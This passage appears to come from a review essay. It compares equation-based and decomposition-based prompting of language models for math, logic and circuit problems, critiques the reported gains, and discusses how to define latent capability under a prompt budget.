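Ye and colleagues suggest that a declarative formulation is easier for a model because it stays closer to the text. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Equation as a Better Intermediate Meaning Representation for Numerical Reasoning*, go further and offer a proof that models must be more accurate at writing equations than programs. They treat a program as a set of equations with an additional rule, that each variable must have a value before another line uses it. Every program is therefore a set of equations, but not the other way round, so the easiest correct set of equations can't take more reasoning than the easiest correct program.

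That last clause is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A model doesn't automatically write the easiest correct version, and greater freedom also allows more mistakes, such as leaving a relation out. One of the paper's own examples shows how this happens. David would have 18 sweets, three times as many as Bob, if he took 2 more. The model wrote

david = david + 2

which is a normal way to update a value in a program. As an equation it has no solution.

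Wang, Dou and colleagues accept that training also matters. They assume that models have seen few equations compared with programs, but could not check this without access to the training data. Their remedy, BRIDGE, first removes the question from the problem to make the model less likely to calculate an answer. The model splits the remaining text into short statements, translates these into equations and only then reads the question. If the equations have no solution, it tries again. With code-davinci-002, BRIDGE scored 74.2 per cent on GSM8K and 78.5 per cent on the algebra textbook problems, each about 2 points above the best earlier result.

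The equations explain only part of this gain. On GSM8K, 108 of the 1,319 replies under BRIDGE contained equations that a program cannot express. Among the problems that BRIDGE solved and a program-writing prompt did not, 20.8 per cent of the GSM8K solutions and 47.8 per cent of the algebra solutions used such equations. The rest of the gain must have come from the splitting, the repeated attempts or chance.

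Ye and colleagues tested more directly whether equations are easier. They measured the probability the model assigned to its own output, assuming that easier translations get higher probabilities. The declarative version had the higher probability on GSM-SYS and CLUTRR, while the program had the higher probability on GSM8K as a whole. Accuracy followed the same pattern. This suggests that neither form is easier in general, which one would not expect if the proof were right.

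### Formula-One Prompting

All these results come from models that wrote a long chain of thought only when the prompt called for one. Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2026), in *Formula-One Prompting*, tried equations on five newer models, which they describe as reasoning models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two sizes of Qwen3. Their prompt is much looser than the five rules. They follow the problem with "Identify givens and target. Write the key equations." The model may then solve the problem step by step, with code, by direct calculation or by elimination, and should verify the result. No external solver is used for the equations, and the prompt doesn't require them to cover every unknown.

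The idea came from a count of training text. Nitarach and colleagues reasoned that a prompt works well if it elicits something the model has often seen. They searched 81.7 trillion tokens of web text for phrases and symbols typical of each method. In a curated collection that makes up about a fifth of this text, patterns associated with equations occurred 69.6 million times, step-by-step phrases 18.4 million times, and patterns associated with program-writing 0.6 million times. These counts suggest that it is wrong to assume equations are rare.

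However, the result depends heavily on what counts as equation language. The patterns include general LaTeX commands for typesetting mathematics, and the fraction command alone appears 23.9 million times. A fraction in a physics article doesn't show someone turning a problem into equations. In an appendix, Nitarach and colleagues checked the result using a smaller set of phrases and LaTeX markers. They counted about 10.8 million equation patterns and 18.8 million step-by-step phrases, and they describe equation patterns as rarer. Neither count measures how often models have seen a word problem followed by a system of equations, so the assumption in the BRIDGE paper remains untested.

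The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

| Test | Problems | Chain of thought | Python program | Formula-One | Gain over chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench (competition mathematics) | 460 | 42.00 | 36.16 | 42.78 | 0.78 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | 1,438 | 55.89 | 42.16 | 57.65 | 1.76 |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 43.00 | 52.00 | 56.30 | 13.30 |
| AICrypto (proofs in cryptography) | 18 | 80.30 | 80.24 | 87.54 | 7.24 |

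The paper's main result is an average gain of 5.76 points over chain of thought. This average gives each test the same weight, so FinanceMath and AICrypto account for about 89 per cent of the gain, though they contain only 218 of the 2,116 problems. If every problem counts equally, the gain is 2.7 points.

### How much of the gain comes from equations

The paper's lead example comes from FinanceMath. An Australian investor wants the expected annual return on a share portfolio. The income return is 2.4 per cent, real earnings growth is 5.0 per cent, inflation is 2.3 per cent, and the price-to-earnings ratio should fall from 14.5 to 14.0, a change of −3.4 per cent. These add up to about 6.25 per cent, and the model reached this value with all four prompts. The answer key has 0.063, and only the Formula-One reply gave the return as a decimal. The others gave 6.3 or 6.252, which the marking program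 counted as wrong. These are compliance errors, so the example does not show that equations helped the model find the return.

Format may well explain much of the FinanceMath gain too. All the prompts for this test requested a number with three decimals, but only the Formula-One prompt had a strict rule for the wording of the last line. The gains were very uneven. GPT-5 improved by 21.5 points over chain of thought and the larger Qwen3 by 26.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.5 and the smaller Qwen3 3.5. It would be odd for equations to help the larger Qwen3 so much more with finance than the smaller one, but models can easily differ in whether they follow a format. Adding the same last-line rule to the chain-of-thought prompt would test this. Until someone does that, the 13.30-point gain is poor evidence about reasoning.

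OlympiadBench and the short-answer part of IMO-Bench allow a better comparison, because Nitarach and colleagues compared the prompts problem by problem. Over 9,163 paired results from the five models, the equation prompt beat chain of thought by 1.58 points. With so many pairs, this gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It came entirely from OlympiadBench, where the equation prompt did 2.32 points better. On the IMO problems it did about a point worse, a difference that could be due to chance.

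The paper lists how individual problems changed only for GPT-5, on every test except FinanceMath. With the equation prompt, GPT-5 solved 168 problems that it missed with chain of thought and missed 144 that it solved with chain of thought, a net gain of 24 out of 1,916. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise about one time in six. This comparison probably doesn't isolate the equation step either, although the paper presents it as doing so, because the net figures match those for the full Formula-One prompt, in which the model also chooses how to solve the equations.

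An older prompt, Formulate-and-Solve, also has the model write equations first, but always has it solve them algebraically. GPT-5 scored 64.00 per cent on FinanceMath with both prompts, which were less than a point apart on the mathematics questions in OlympiadBench. Letting the model choose a solving method therefore seems to add little. Telling the model to reason step by step after writing the equations did not help either, as one would expect from models that already reason at length.

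As a negative control, Nitarach and colleagues asked three models to sort lists of words alphabetically, a task that involves no equations. GPT-5 fell from 96.0 per cent with chain of thought to 46.8 with the equation prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.4 to 56.0. The smaller Qwen3 model lost only 4.8 points. GPT-5 tried to treat sorting as an algebra problem about permutations, with index variables and formulas. Nitarach and colleagues rightly warn against using the prompt for everything, but they also report that the replies had consistent errors in answer format and only occasional mistakes in sorting. Much of the loss here too therefore comes from failing to follow the required format, which shows that a prompt can change a score greatly without much change in whether the model can do the task.

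### Correct equations, wrong answers

Nitarach and colleagues also examined why the equation prompt fails. They had three other language models classify 88 wrong answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By majority vote, the equations were correct in 73.3 per cent of the cases and the error came later. In 25.6 per cent, a wrong equation led to the wrong answer. All three models gave the same classification in only 60 per cent of the cases, but each model separately classified the equations as correct in 65 to 73 per cent, so the overall result is fairly solid.

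The paper presents this as support for the method, since the equation step seems reliable. But if the models usually find the right equations even on problems they fail, a prompt that improves the equations can repair only about a quarter of the remaining failures. It would help to know how often the equations were right in failed chain-of-thought answers. If the share was similar, the prompt mostly elicited something the models did anyway. "Correct" is also a weaker standard here than in the earlier studies, because a model can write down the right law of physics and still omit a condition the problem needs.

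The models rarely detected wrong equations, whereas a solver at least reports when equations contradict each other. When Nitarach and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its equations before solving them, accuracy on FinanceMath rose from 64.0 to 64.5 per cent. The check corrected 9 answers but introduced 8 new errors. All 200 replies described the equations as verified, and none changed an equation.

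### Separating set-up from calculation

A model can set up a problem correctly and still get the final answer wrong, and several studies have tried to score the two separately. *Program of Equations Thoughts to Solve Algebra Word Problems* (Lin, 2025) used PEN, a collection of algebra problems with human-written equations. Given worked examples, the models wrote correct equations for 97.5 per cent of the problems, about 3 points more than the share that chain of thought answered correctly. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 82.8 per cent when Python solved its equations and 83.0 per cent with chain of thought. When the same problems contained awkward large numbers, chain of thought fell to 45.7 per cent and the equation method to 68.7. Python can calculate with large numbers accurately, so the equation method's drop means that calculation was not the only difficulty.

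Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, split each problem into two tests. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model has to write an expression for her earnings, 12 × (50/60), in one test, and calculate the value of this expression in the other. Without written steps, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were consistently better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on the calculations, 17.6 on expressions with numbers and 6.7 on expressions with letters in place of the numbers. This closely fits the results with code-davinci-002, since the models could often write the equations but needed written steps to solve them.

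Cheng and colleagues also found signs of the two stages inside a single forward pass. In Llama 3 8B, on problems with one or two operations, information about the operation reached the last token around layers 13 and 14, the numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the result began to appear at layer 18. When they copied the internal state for "x − y" into a problem about 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. So on very easy problems, the model internally formed something like an equation before it had the answer.

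Chung and Toshniwal (2026), in *Investigating Equation-Only Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that setting up the equations is the harder part. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K solutions with all the explanations removed. One version of the training data kept the numbers (12/60 = 0.2), another replaced them with bare labels (v0/v1 = v2), and a third used descriptive names such as hourly_rate. They scored the model's own final answer separately from the answer a program calculated from the model's equations.

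| Training | Model's own answer | Calculated from its equations |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.24 | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.95 | not applicable |
| Equations with numbers | 67.85 | 67.63 |
| Equations with bare labels | 52.46 | 58.91 |
| Equations with descriptive names | 66.41 | 60.50 |

With numbers, it made no difference whether the model or the program did the arithmetic, so nearly all the errors must be in the equations. This does not really contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose models had to evaluate a whole expression at once. A model that writes 12/60 = 0.2 and then 0.2 × 50 = 10 calculates one operation at a time and can read each result back. When the format lets a model write out the calculation, most of the remaining errors are in setting up the equations.

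Chung and Toshniwal report that removing the explanations lowered the score by about 17 points compared with the untrained model. But ordinary fine-tuning also made the model worse, and compared with that baseline the drop is 9 points. They also conclude that meaningful names are crucial for learning the structure of equations, because bare labels scored 14 points lower than descriptive names. But the difference shrinks to 1.6 points when a program does the calculation (last column), which is a better measure of structure. On a second test with altered numbers and settings, it was 6 points. Bare labels seem to lower scores mainly because the model loses track of the values they stand for.

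Descriptive names do not guarantee a correct set-up either. In one of the training examples, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The solution divides the price by a variable called divisor_two and then multiplies the parents' gift by the same variable. It correctly finds that Betty needs $5 more, but it uses one name for two unrelated quantities that both happen to equal 2. If Betty had a third of the price instead, changing that variable to 3 would also raise her grandparents' gift from $30 to $45.

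## Which structure suits which problem

Decomposition suits problems whose unknowns a model can find one after another, while whole-system equations suit problems whose unknowns depend on each other. You can tell the two apart by drawing an arrow from one quantity to another whenever calculating the second requires the first. If the arrows never form a loop, the model can calculate the quantities in an order where each step uses only known values. Quantities in a loop have to be found together, because none of them can be calculated first.

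The cafeteria problem has no loop, since the number of apples after lunch (3) leads to the number after the purchase (9). The soccer problem has one, because Mario's and Luigi's years depend on each other. Subtracting 3 and halving also solves it, but only after someone has done the algebra that removes the loop. The problem about Bob's apples has no loop, but equations worked better there, probably because the story presents the steps in reverse. The advantage of equations on algebra textbook problems may therefore come partly from loops and partly from awkward storytelling.

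Larger problems often mix the two kinds. A model can then treat each loop as one unit, write equations for the unknowns inside it, and work through the units in order.

### A circuit with a loop

An electric circuit shows what goes wrong when a split cuts through a loop. A 10-volt source feeds two pairs of resistors, and each pair runs in series to ground (0 volts). The first pair is 1 ohm (Ω) followed by 2 Ω, with voltage a at its midpoint. The second is 6 Ω followed by 2 Ω, with voltage b at its midpoint. Another 2 Ω resistor joins the two midpoints, making the circuit a bridge.

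The obvious split treats each pair as a sub-problem. Two resistors in a row share the voltage in proportion to their resistance, so

a = 10 × 2 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 6.67 V
b = 10 × 2 ÷ (6 + 2) = 2.5 V

Each answer would be right without the joining resistor. With it, current flows from a to b, which lowers a and raises b.

The equations for the whole circuit state that the current into each midpoint equals the current out of it. The current through a resistor is the voltage across it divided by its resistance, so

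(10 − a) ÷ 1 = a ÷ 2 + (a − b) ÷ 2
(10 − b) ÷ 6 + (a − b) ÷ 2 = b ÷ 2

Multiplying the first equation by 2 and the second by 6 gives

4a − b = 20
3a − 7b = −10

The solution is a = 6 V and b = 4 V, so the joining resistor carries (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 1 ampere (A).

A better split gets the same result. Take out the joining resistor and replace everything else with its Thévenin equivalent, a single source and a single resistor that affect the joining resistor in exactly the same way. The source has the difference between the two separate answers, 6.67 − 2.5 ≈ 4.17 V. To find the resistance, replace the 10-volt source with a plain wire. The first pair then contributes 0.67 Ω and the second 1.5 Ω, about 2.17 Ω in total. The current through the joining resistor is

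4.17 ÷ (2.17 + 2) = 1 A

This current lowers a by 0.67 V to 6 V and raises b by 1.5 V to 4 V. Decomposition therefore fails here only if it ignores how the parts affect each other. The useful answer to the sub-problem is the rule that the voltage between the midpoints is 4.17 minus 2.17 times the current. A prompt that asks for one number per part does not allow that answer.

The parts can also be solved in turn, each using the latest result from the other. Starting from b = 2.5, the first equation gives a ≈ 5.63, the second then gives b ≈ 3.84, and another round gives 5.96 and 3.98. Each round removes about 89 per cent of the remaining error. This works better when the halves affect each other less. With a joining resistor of 0.1 Ω, each round would remove only about 18 per cent. With 200 Ω, the two separate answers would be wrong by only 0.01 and 0.03 V, so a model could ignore the loop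 for most purposes.

### Splits that respect shared unknowns

*An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the same problem. Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. Either meeting is easy to arrange on its own, but if Alice sees Charlie in the afternoon, she has no time left for Bob. The two sub-problems can't be solved independently because both meetings use Alice's time.

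The ACONIC method uses a program to split the problem by putting its unknowns into overlapping groups. Every condition must fit inside at least one group, and unknowns shared by neighbouring groups must have the same values in each. A problem's treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one. If ten unknowns form a chain in which each affects only the next, groups of two are enough, so the treewidth is 1. If all ten affect each other directly, one group must contain them all, so the treewidth is 9 and splitting doesn't make the problem smaller.

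Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested whether splitting a problem helps when its conditions interlock, using stories that contain a list of logical conditions. The model chose true or false for each unknown over several rounds, and a program reported any condition that failed. Showing the model only the group of conditions around the failed one, instead of every condition, raised the completion rate from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5 to 36.5 per cent for Llama 3 70B. So a careful split can help even with interlocking conditions. But the program needed the conditions in formal notation to find the groups, and a solver could have used the same notation to solve the problem, as the researchers acknowledge.

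*DRAGON* (2026) describes a similar approach to large optimisation problems. A language model selects a part of the current solution to improve, and extra constraints summarise the part that stays fixed, much as the Thévenin equivalent summarises the rest of the circuit.

### Logic-grid puzzles and textual entailment

Logic-grid or "zebra" puzzles are a popular test of interlocking conditions. Each house in a row has, for example, a different owner, pet and favourite drink, and clues such as "Peter lives directly left of the person who eats spaghetti" determine who lives where. A puzzle with N houses and M features has (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements (*From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, 2026), which ranges from 4 for the smallest puzzles in the ZebraLogic collection (2×2) to about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest (6×6). Some clues settle a value at once, so *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026)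 goes a little too far in describing such puzzles as requiring "the simultaneous resolution of all dependencies". Harder puzzles, though, often require trying a value and going back if it leads to a contradiction.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares these puzzles with textual entailment, where the model decides whether a statement follows from a set of sentences about science. GPT-4o either reasoned in prose or wrote a program in Python or Prolog, a language for stating logical rules. Some prompts included a worked example in declarative style, which turned each sentence of a puzzle into a constraint. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

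| GPT-4o's method | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | All puzzles | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 77.9 | 8.9 | 28.2 | 81.8 |
| Prolog, no example | 64.6 | 15.0 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Python, no example | 69.7 | 26.5 | 38.1 | not tested |
| Prolog, declarative example | 96.8 | 44.0 | 58.8 | not tested |
| Python, declarative example | 96.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 | not tested |

He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem involves a large search but little unstated knowledge. The solver beat chain of thought by 71.7 to 28.2 on puzzles but lost by 27.4 to 81.8 on entailment. However, the entailment score comes from Prolog without an example, a prompt that scored only 28.9 on the puzzles. An example might have helped with entailment too. Still, a gap of 54 points is very large, and the explanation is plausible. Sentences about plants absorbing carbon dioxide rely on background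 knowledge, and a solver cannot use an assumption that the model has not written down.

The two Python rows are close to a direct comparison of procedural and declarative formulations. GPT-4o tended to write procedural code that skipped steps when it had no example, but wrote constraints when given one, and its score nearly doubled. The computer ran the program in both cases, so the ability to run code does not explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from seeing a suitable library in the example.

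Even with the declarative Python example, accuracy fell from 87.5 per cent on 3×3 puzzles to 42.5 per cent on 5×5 and 12.5 per cent on 6×6. Either the translation got worse or the search ran out of time, because solvers stay exact as puzzles grow. The Prolog results suggest the search ran out of time, since accuracy on four-house puzzles fell from 70 per cent with five features to zero with six.

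GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and chain of thought has since become much better at these puzzles. *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) cites a score of 88 per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini on large ZebraLogic puzzles, such as those with four houses and five features. On new puzzles of that size with five irrelevant clues each, o3-mini solved only 42 per cent.

### Long deductions

Deducing a conclusion from stated rules usually proceeds in one direction, because each step uses only facts the model already has. A chain of thought should therefore be enough if the model makes few errors.

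Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, tested this on three standard sets of deduction problems. Translating the problems for a solver changed the average scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Reasoner and GPT-5 by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Earlier systems built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o had gained 11.6 to 26 points from solvers on ProofWriter, one of these sets. Those systems also used techniques such as voting and repeated correction, but the newer models would have had little to gain from them because they already scored at least 96.4 per cent with chain of thought.

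The solver was more useful for longer deductions. The researchers generated problems that need up to 17 steps. In each problem, the model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined.

| Steps needed | Chain of thought (%) | Solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

These overall scores overstate how well both methods reason. On the longest problems, chain of thought was right 94 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "undetermined", but only about 36 per cent of the time when the statement was true or false. The solver scored 98 and 57 per cent. A model that fails to complete a proof and a solver that is missing a rule probably both tend to answer "undetermined", so some failures are marked correct. The solver's advantage on the longest proofs is therefore about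 21 points rather than 14. However, the researchers generated the problems from logical formulas, which may make the sentences easier to translate back, and they treat the solver's advantage as an upper limit.

Using a solver can also lower accuracy. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) identifies translation quality as the bottleneck in many such systems. GPT-5-nano is an extreme case, scoring 98.8 per cent on ProofWriter with chain of thought but 45.0 per cent when it had to translate the problems for a solver.

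### Loop and node equations in CircuChain

*CircuChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested five models on circuits described in text, with ten circuits of each of five types. Each circuit had two tasks. One required the models to solve it with loop equations, which set the sum of the voltages around any closed loop to zero, and the other with node equations, which balance the currents at each junction, as in the bridge example. The prompt also fixed the sign conventions, for example that loop currents run clockwise unless otherwise specified in the problem. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

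| Model | Loop equations | Node equations | Three loops | T-network | Bridge | Ladder | Dependent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 72 | 85 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 68 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 75 |
| o4-mini | 64 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 80 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Ravishankara suggests that models may know node equations better because circuit simulators use them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with node equations, but the other three models did better with loop equations.

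GPT-5 did worst on the T-network, which has only two loops, and the reasons for its failures do not fit the argument about loops at all. The high scores on ladders and lower ones on bridges do seem to fit it, because combining resistors step by step from the far end simplifies a ladder with one source but not a bridge.

Ravishankara had GPT-5 label each failure. Compliance errors were answers that had the right size but the wrong sign, or that used the wrong type of equation. Competence errors included wrong equations, wrong calculations and invented components. GPT-5 made compliance errors on 34 per cent of tasks and no competence errors, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 made compliance errors on 7 per cent and competence errors on 28 per cent. If the labels are right, GPT-5 could solve the equations for every bridge, and it scored 50 per cent only because it used wrong signs and methods.

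Ravishankara sees a trade-off between model strength and following instructions. The evidence is weak because each failure received only one label, so a model that gets the equations wrong has little chance to show a compliance error. With competence errors excluded, the share of compliance errors was 34 per cent for GPT-5, 35 for o4-mini, 10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9 for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.5 is about as strong as GPT-5 on this test, yet its share was close to that of the much weaker GPT-4o.

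The proposed cause is that models follow textbook habits instead of the instructions. The test used 52 ordinary tasks and 48 traps, where the correct answer looks unusual, such as a negative clockwise current. GPT-5 failed 16 of the ordinary tasks and 18 of the traps, so unusual answers explain few of its errors.

A wrong sign can also mean that the model misread the circuit, which is a competence error. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (Chen, Sun and Zhang, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66 of 83 undergraduate problems, most of them with diagrams. In 6 of the 17 failures it misread which way round a source was, and in 5 it confused the direction of a current. The researchers added a separate check of the sources, a circuit simulator to test the answers, and human review of persistent disagreements, which raised the total to 81.

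CircuChain has only 20 tasks per circuit type, so a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points. GPT-5 also judged its own failures, and a second model agreed with its division into compliance and competence errors in only 80 per cent of 50 sampled cases. Most importantly, no prompt asked the model to decompose the circuit. Loop and node equations both describe the whole circuit, so the test can't show whether decomposition would help.

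### Comparing the two structures directly

Few researchers have compared decomposition and whole-system equations on the same problems, and those who have usually paired the equations with a solver. Kao, Wang and Hsieh (2024), in *Solving for X and Beyond*, tested GPT-3.5 on word problems with up to five unknowns. In their method, Formulate-and-Solve, the model receives instructions for writing equations and generates its own worked examples, and a solver then solves the equations it writes. Their comparison also includes the prompt from He-Yueya and colleagues, which has rules and three examples, again with a solver.

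| Unknowns | Chain of thought | Plan-and-solve | He-Yueya's rules, with solver | Formulate-and-Solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 51.7 | 89.7 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 67.0 | 93.7 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 55.2 | 93.8 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 8.9 | 21.5 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 71.4 |

Planning the steps did not help as the number of unknowns grew, which is expected if the unknowns form loops. But equations with a solver did no better at five unknowns when the worked examples came from simpler problems. On a smaller sample of problems with five unknowns, Formulate-and-Solve scored 66.7 per cent with the solver and 15.0 per cent when GPT-3.5 solved the equations itself, so most of its advantage came from the solver. The problems also suited equations unusually well, because Kao and colleagues had a model write each new equation and then turn it into a sentence. They also counted unknowns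 rather than loops, but five unknowns in a chain are easy to find one at a time.

*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) compared two prompts. The decomposition prompt asked the model to solve sub-problems in order. The other asked for a single SymPy program that defines the unknowns and constraints, solves the problem and checks the result. With GPT-5-nano, the program prompt scored 61.7 per cent on AIME problems and the decomposition prompt scored 48.3 per cent. On the easier MATH-500, their scores were almost equal, at 90.8 and 91.2 per cent. When the researchers removed the checks and replaced SymPy with ordinary numerical Python, the program prompt's AIME score fell to 48.3 per cent, the same as decomposition. The advantage therefore seems to come from the algebra software and the checks rather than from treating the problem as a whole.

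The scores for decomposition may also be too low. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model set to high effort, solved only 11.6 per cent of the AIME problems with it. In the experiments by He, Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-32B must have solved at least 82 per cent of the 2024 AIME, since erasing its chain lowered its score by 82 points. A tight output limit could explain the low score for decomposition, and it would favour the programs because they were shorter, averaging 699 tokens against 1,962 for decomposition.

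For problems without loops, explicitly splitting the work into sub-tasks can waste tokens. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), ordinary chain of thought scored 93.2 per cent on GSM8K with about 400 tokens per problem. A method that planned the sub-tasks and carried them out in separate calls scored 92.3 per cent with about 2,440 tokens.

A model can also write the equations in parts and still solve them together. *OptiTree* (2025) does this for industrial optimisation problems by first looking for a standard textbook problem inside the larger one. Manual checks confirmed a correct match for more than 63 per cent of the problems. Starting from the standard problem's equations made the full set more accurate, though the researchers supplied correct equations for that part, which would help any model.

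Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested whether a model can choose a suitable structure by itself. They rewrote problems by listing sub-goals, recasting the problem as a different type of task, or removing surface detail. Whole-system equations were not a separate option. Listing sub-goals raised accuracy on classification problems by 16.7 points, while recasting those problems lowered it by 23.6. When GPT-4o chose without guidance whether and how to rewrite new problems, accuracy on the ones it rewrote fell by an average of 5.6 points across eight models. When its prompt included a table of which rewrite had worked for which type of problem, accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by 11.0 points. The gains ranged from 2.0 points for GPT-5-mini to 31.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models. With the table, GPT-4o left more than four fifths of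 the problems unchanged, so the average gain over all problems was only 2 points.

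## What a gain from a prompt shows about latent capability

Llama 3.1 8B got far more problems right after GPT-4o used that table to rewrite them. GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its rewrites may have contained part of the solution. So although Llama's weights did not change, the gain does not prove that it could already solve these problems and that the original wording got in the way.

The inference from a better score to a latent capability has four steps:

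1. The score rose by more than chance would explain.
2. It rose because the model solved more problems, not because the marking program accepted more replies.
3. The prompt did not supply what the model was missing.
4. The ability was therefore in the weights before anyone wrote the prompt.

Chance could account for many of the small differences in the Lean experiment, and the large gain on StrategyQA came mostly because the marking program could read more of the replies. Researchers can settle such doubts with more questions and better marking. Showing that the prompt supplied nothing essential is much harder, and saying what it means for an ability to be "in the weights" is harder still.

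Even if all four steps hold, the ability may be narrower than it looks. Holtzman and Tan describe McCoy and colleagues' work on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Models did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and far worse with others. A prompt that gets a model to decode a shift of 13 has therefore elicited a narrower ability than decoding shift ciphers in general.

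### Why the definition needs a budget

The elicitation gap compares a score with the best one possible within a budget. If only the prompt may change, we can call that best score the model's elicited capability and spell out the budget:

E(L, I, T) = max S(p) over all prompts p that have at most L tokens, carry at most I bits of information and let the model write at most T tokens

S(p) is the score with prompt p. T is the limit on the tokens the model can write across all its attempts at a problem, and it limits computation because each token takes a forward pass. Information is harder to count, but one way is to fix a list of K prompts before anyone sees the test questions. Choosing one of them then adds at most log₂ K bits.

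In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) set no budget and construct a single transformer, with fixed weights, that can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions are to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a particular digit, or halt. The transformer carries them out one by one and writes down each step, so it can reconstruct the state of the tapes. If a Turing machine needs t steps to compute a function, the transformer writes on the order of t log t tokens.

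The prompt cannot be a list of answers, because the same prompt works for every input and there are infinitely many possible inputs. The transformer cannot have memorised every function either. It contributes only the ability to run programs, and the prompt supplies everything specific to the task. Yet without a budget, we would have to say that this transformer has a latent capability for every task a computer can do.

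Qiu and colleagues designed the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so their theorem does not show that a trained model can run any program reliably. But trained models follow written procedures to some extent, so the same problem arises in a milder form.

Limiting the prompt's length would not be enough to solve this. Cázares's local test had 400 yes-or-no problems, whose answers would fit in 50 bytes, and even the short prompt that did well had 385 bytes. New test problems would make a list of answers useless, but a prompt could still explain a general method. A page on Gaussian elimination, for example, would also help with new systems of equations, and a model that did not know the method might learn it from the page.

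The budget makes some gains much easier to interpret. Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen wordings, so choosing the best one added at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Even encoded letter by letter, "Let's think step by step" takes fewer than 200 bits, and none of them is about arithmetic. Yet accuracy on MultiArith more than quadrupled. The sentence could not have contained the method for these problems, so the model must already have had it. This argument is weaker for a prompt with five rules and three solved problems. It is weaker still for problems that GPT-4o rewrote one at a time, because each rewrite adds new information.

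### Competence, performance and trying

Cognitive scientists have long separated what a person knows from what the person shows on a test. Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines and asked when a machine's odd failures reflect a deep difference from people and when they reflect only a superficial one.

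Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it does not depend on human knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction to doubt language models' successes but take their failures at face value, and they see this as a bias in favour of humans.

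They argue that a model can fail a test because of auxiliary factors, which are not part of the ability being tested, just as a student can fail an exam because of nerves. One such factor is an extra demand in the task. Hu and Frank compared two tests of grammar. In one, the model had to state which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the stated judgements. A model can evidently track agreement between subject and verb without being good at answering questions about it.

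Too little computation is another auxiliary factor, and it gives the clearest cases of latent capability. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal computation many times before it produces a word. They had it complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The model ranked "jars" highest after few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and the text were the same throughout, so the extra computation cannot have supplied any missing knowledge.

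Other cases are less clear because people disagree about what belongs to the ability. Webb and colleagues found that models could solve letter-string analogies. Lewis and Mitchell changed the order of the alphabet, saw the scores fall and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the changed task requires counting positions, which the models did badly without a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to this reply. Their test is whether the failure comes from parts of the system that do not explain its success in normal cases. The test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the model works inside, which a higher score with an interpreter does not establish.

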